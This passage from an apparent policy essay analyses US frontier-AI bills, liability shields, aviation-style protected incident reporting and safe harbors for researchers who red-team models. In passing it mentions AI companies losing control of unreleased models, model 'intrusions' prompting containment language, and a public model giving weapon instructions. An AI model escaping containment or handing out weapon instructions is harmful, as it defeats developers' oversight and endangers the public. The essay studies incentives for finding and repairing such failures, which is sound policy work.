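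Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and willful violators can go to prison for up to ten years. The order normally also covers modified copies of the model, so the developer could not escape it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

Unlike a cure period, this chance to cure has no fixed length, and a successful cure prevents or ends a shutdown instead of canceling a fine. It could still encourage developers to delay repairs. Suppose a repair costs $30 million and takes 30 days, and the model earns $20 million a day. If the Secretary always gave notice and waited for the repair, the developer would lose nothing by waiting for the notice. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown without notice, the developer would lose $600 million in earnings during the repair. Repairing early would then cost less on average if the chance of such an order was above about 4.8%.

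A developer's reason to move first therefore comes from the power to act without notice. But that power covers only present or impending dangers. A weakness that might become catastrophic in next year's model would be left to the verifier, whose recommendations the developer may be free to ignore.

### The bill's progress and its Senate rivals

The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by 9 September. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Subramanyam also wanted to add language on containing models, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on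 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft, endorsed the July version after the sponsors narrowed the part that overrides state law. That part would still stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets. In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal act. Trahan's office argues that with several enforcers, the federal government is not "a single point of failure".

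Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill's override of state law never expires. It also objects that developers would still decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it, when they have a strong incentive to say yes. It credits the bill with letting the government halt a model after release. The second objection also applies to repairs, because a developer that weighs the benefits for itself can decide that a recommended repair isn't worth the delay.

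In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were drafting a rival bill. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) cited sources who said it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

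A duty of care could fill the largest gap in the House bill. A developer that knew of a dangerous fault and ignored a verifier's recommendation would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable steps. A careful developer could also use its test records as evidence, which would give it a reason to look for faults. But if the secretary had to request the proof each time, the duty's effect would depend largely on how often the secretary asked and who examined the response.

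Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a separate AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles for legislation that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, set out in October.

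In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked senators for binding government-written standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Public Knowledge also signed, so it evidently thought the House bill insufficient despite supporting it. The signatories did not ask for leniency toward developers that report failures. They argued that AI companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow.

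### Shields against lawsuits

Frontier developers may worry more about lawsuits from people their models have harmed than about a regulator's fine. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from some of these suits if they accept outside oversight. Private bodies, authorized and supervised by the government, would certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims, which are civil suits over injuries or losses, when customers misuse their models.

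The case for a liability shield is that courts decide what counted as reasonable care only after something has gone wrong, whereas a developer that knows the standard in advance can spend its money on meeting it. The shield also gives developers a reason to volunteer for oversight that a legislature might never manage to impose.

An early version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. Virginia has since passed a law on independent verifiers, but DLA Piper notes that the law imposes no requirements.

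Critics of liability shields worry about risks that the certifier doesn't know about. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues for making developers pay for the risks they create, partly because this pushes them to use what they know about their own systems. Suppose a certifier requires ten tests and a developer's engineers suspect a fault that none of the ten would reveal. The company would normally have a reason to run an eleventh test, because it might prevent a ruinous lawsuit, but a shield removes that reason by protecting the company whether or not it runs the test.

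A certification shield therefore rewards developers only for the searching that the certifier's list requires. The shield can cover serious injuries, and the certifier could check repairs, but it works badly if developers can pick the least demanding of several competing certifiers.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) would protect AI developers from civil claims over products that professionals such as doctors or lawyers use in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation and update it within 30 days of discovering a significant new way the product fails. Professionals would then learn about known failures quickly and could work around them. But the deadline starts with discovery, so a developer that never looks for failures has none to report. The bill also wouldn't require developers to fix the failures they disclose.

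Brundage and colleagues include a conditional safe harbor among the ideas in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The conditions would matter more than the size of the protection. Suppose one developer gives an auditor full access to its systems. The auditor finds six failures, and the developer repairs five by the deadline. Another developer hands over only documents, and the auditor finds nothing. A safe harbor would protect the second developer and not the first if it required a clean report, or if it required developers to have repaired everything the auditor found.

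To avoid this, the safe harbor would have to depend on how deeply the auditor could look. It could use the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, and offer no protection at the lowest level. Protection could also expire when the audit's conclusions do. A safe harbor with these terms would come close to meeting all three tests if it also required an auditor to confirm the repairs.

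In June 2026, Anthropic argued the opposite, that compliance should confer no safe harbor. A good argument for this is that the methods for testing frontier models are immature, so a developer could comply fully and still miss a dangerous failure, and the threat of liability would keep it looking. The drawback is that a developer gets no protection for finding and reporting its own failure, and people suing it could use the report.

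Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress after Politico published a confidential version in October. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without licenses, it would be harder to stop a developer from hiring a lenient evaluator to confirm its repairs. Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's wording on overriding state laws.

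### What aviation forgives

Supporters of protected reporting often point to aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

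The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports. It removes identifying details before adding a report to its database, and warns the industry about hazards.

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or a suspended license, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or cases that show the pilot is unqualified. It also does not cover pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

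The United States also has two programs that go further and deal with repairs.

| Program | Who gets protection | What they must do | Who checks the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | Report within 10 days | Nobody |
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Employees of participating airlines | Report, and complete any corrective action, such as retraining | A committee from the FAA, the airline and usually a union |
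| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Airlines and other companies | Report before the FAA finds out, stop the violation and make a lasting fix | The FAA |

The voluntary disclosure program is the closest model for AI because it forgives a company's violations, not only an individual's mistakes. AI engineers have no license for a regulator to suspend, so the immunity given to pilots would do little for them. The nearest equivalent would be a guarantee that developers will not punish staff who report an honest mistake, such as letting a test continue after an alert.

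There is good evidence that protecting people who report problems leads to more reports. NASA has received more than two million. In Denmark, a 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected those who did. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the law's first year, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company. Only 40 to 50 of these concerned aircraft that had come too close together, but that was still roughly three times as many as before. The law also punished controllers who failed to report, so the increase was not due to protection alone.

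It is harder to show that the reports made flying safer. US airline travel became much safer over the following decades, but much else changed too. After the 1974 crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. That equipment probably prevented some of the accidents the reports were meant to prevent. The number of reports doesn't measure the number of mistakes either, because people may have become more willing to report them. The system uncovers hazards, and individual warnings have led to repairs, but nobody knows how many lives it has saved.

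The Southwest Airlines case shows what can go wrong when a regulator accepts a disclosure without checking the repair. In March 2007 the airline told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. Under the FAA's disclosure program, it should have stopped flying them at once. Instead it kept flying them for about another week, on 1,451 flights, and an FAA supervisor knew. Six of the aircraft had cracks. The case became public in 2008 after two FAA inspectors took it to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. The Transportation Department's Inspector General blamed an overly close relationship between the airline and the local FAA office.

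The incentive worked in the sense that Southwest found a serious failure and reported it. The program failed at the repair, which was the easiest part to check because an inspector could have seen whether the aircraft were flying. A regulator would have far more trouble telling whether a developer had removed a fault from a model.

### Protection for outside researchers

The other way to get failures reported is to protect the outsiders who find them. Many AI companies' terms of use forbid the kinds of prompts that researchers need to test a model's safeguards. A researcher who uses such prompts can lose access to the model and might face a lawsuit under laws against hacking or bypassing copyright protections. The California report on frontier policy recommended protecting these researchers, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and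 colleagues, had already described how to do so.

The proposal asks companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that testing. The technical safe harbor matters because a company can end a research project by closing an account, without going to court. To keep companies from protecting only friendly researchers, the proposal suggests that independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, or that researchers could appeal a suspension.

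One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers, and a company that must hesitate before closing an account may give an attacker more time. Registering researchers in advance would reduce this risk, but it would also exclude people who stumble on a flaw while using a model for something else. The protection would also need a disclosure deadline like those used for software vulnerabilities.

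These safe harbors can make leniency for developers work better by raising the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, four sources of detection, including researchers, each had a 2% chance of exposing a failure, for a combined chance of about 7.8%. If protection raised the researchers' chance to 5%, the combined chance would be about 10.6%. That would exceed the 8.6% chance of outside detection needed to make searching worthwhile for a company that thought it had a 50% chance of having a failure and could count on a full waiver for reporting one.

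Researchers can also check a repair by running the same test again, as long as the company has not closed their accounts. Their tests can find some serious failures, such as a public model that gives useful instructions for making a weapon. But researchers usually can't see models that developers use only internally, and both OpenAI's intrusion and Anthropic's incidents began in internal tests. A licensed verifier with access to those systems would have a much better chance of finding such failures.

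If developers lost a self-disclosure credit whenever a researcher found a flaw first, they might still try to keep researchers out. A legislature could avoid this by letting a developer keep part of the credit if the researcher told the developer about the flaw privately and the developer promptly reported and repaired it. Only a developer that found the flaw first would get the full credit, so developers would have a reason both to search for flaws and to let researchers in.
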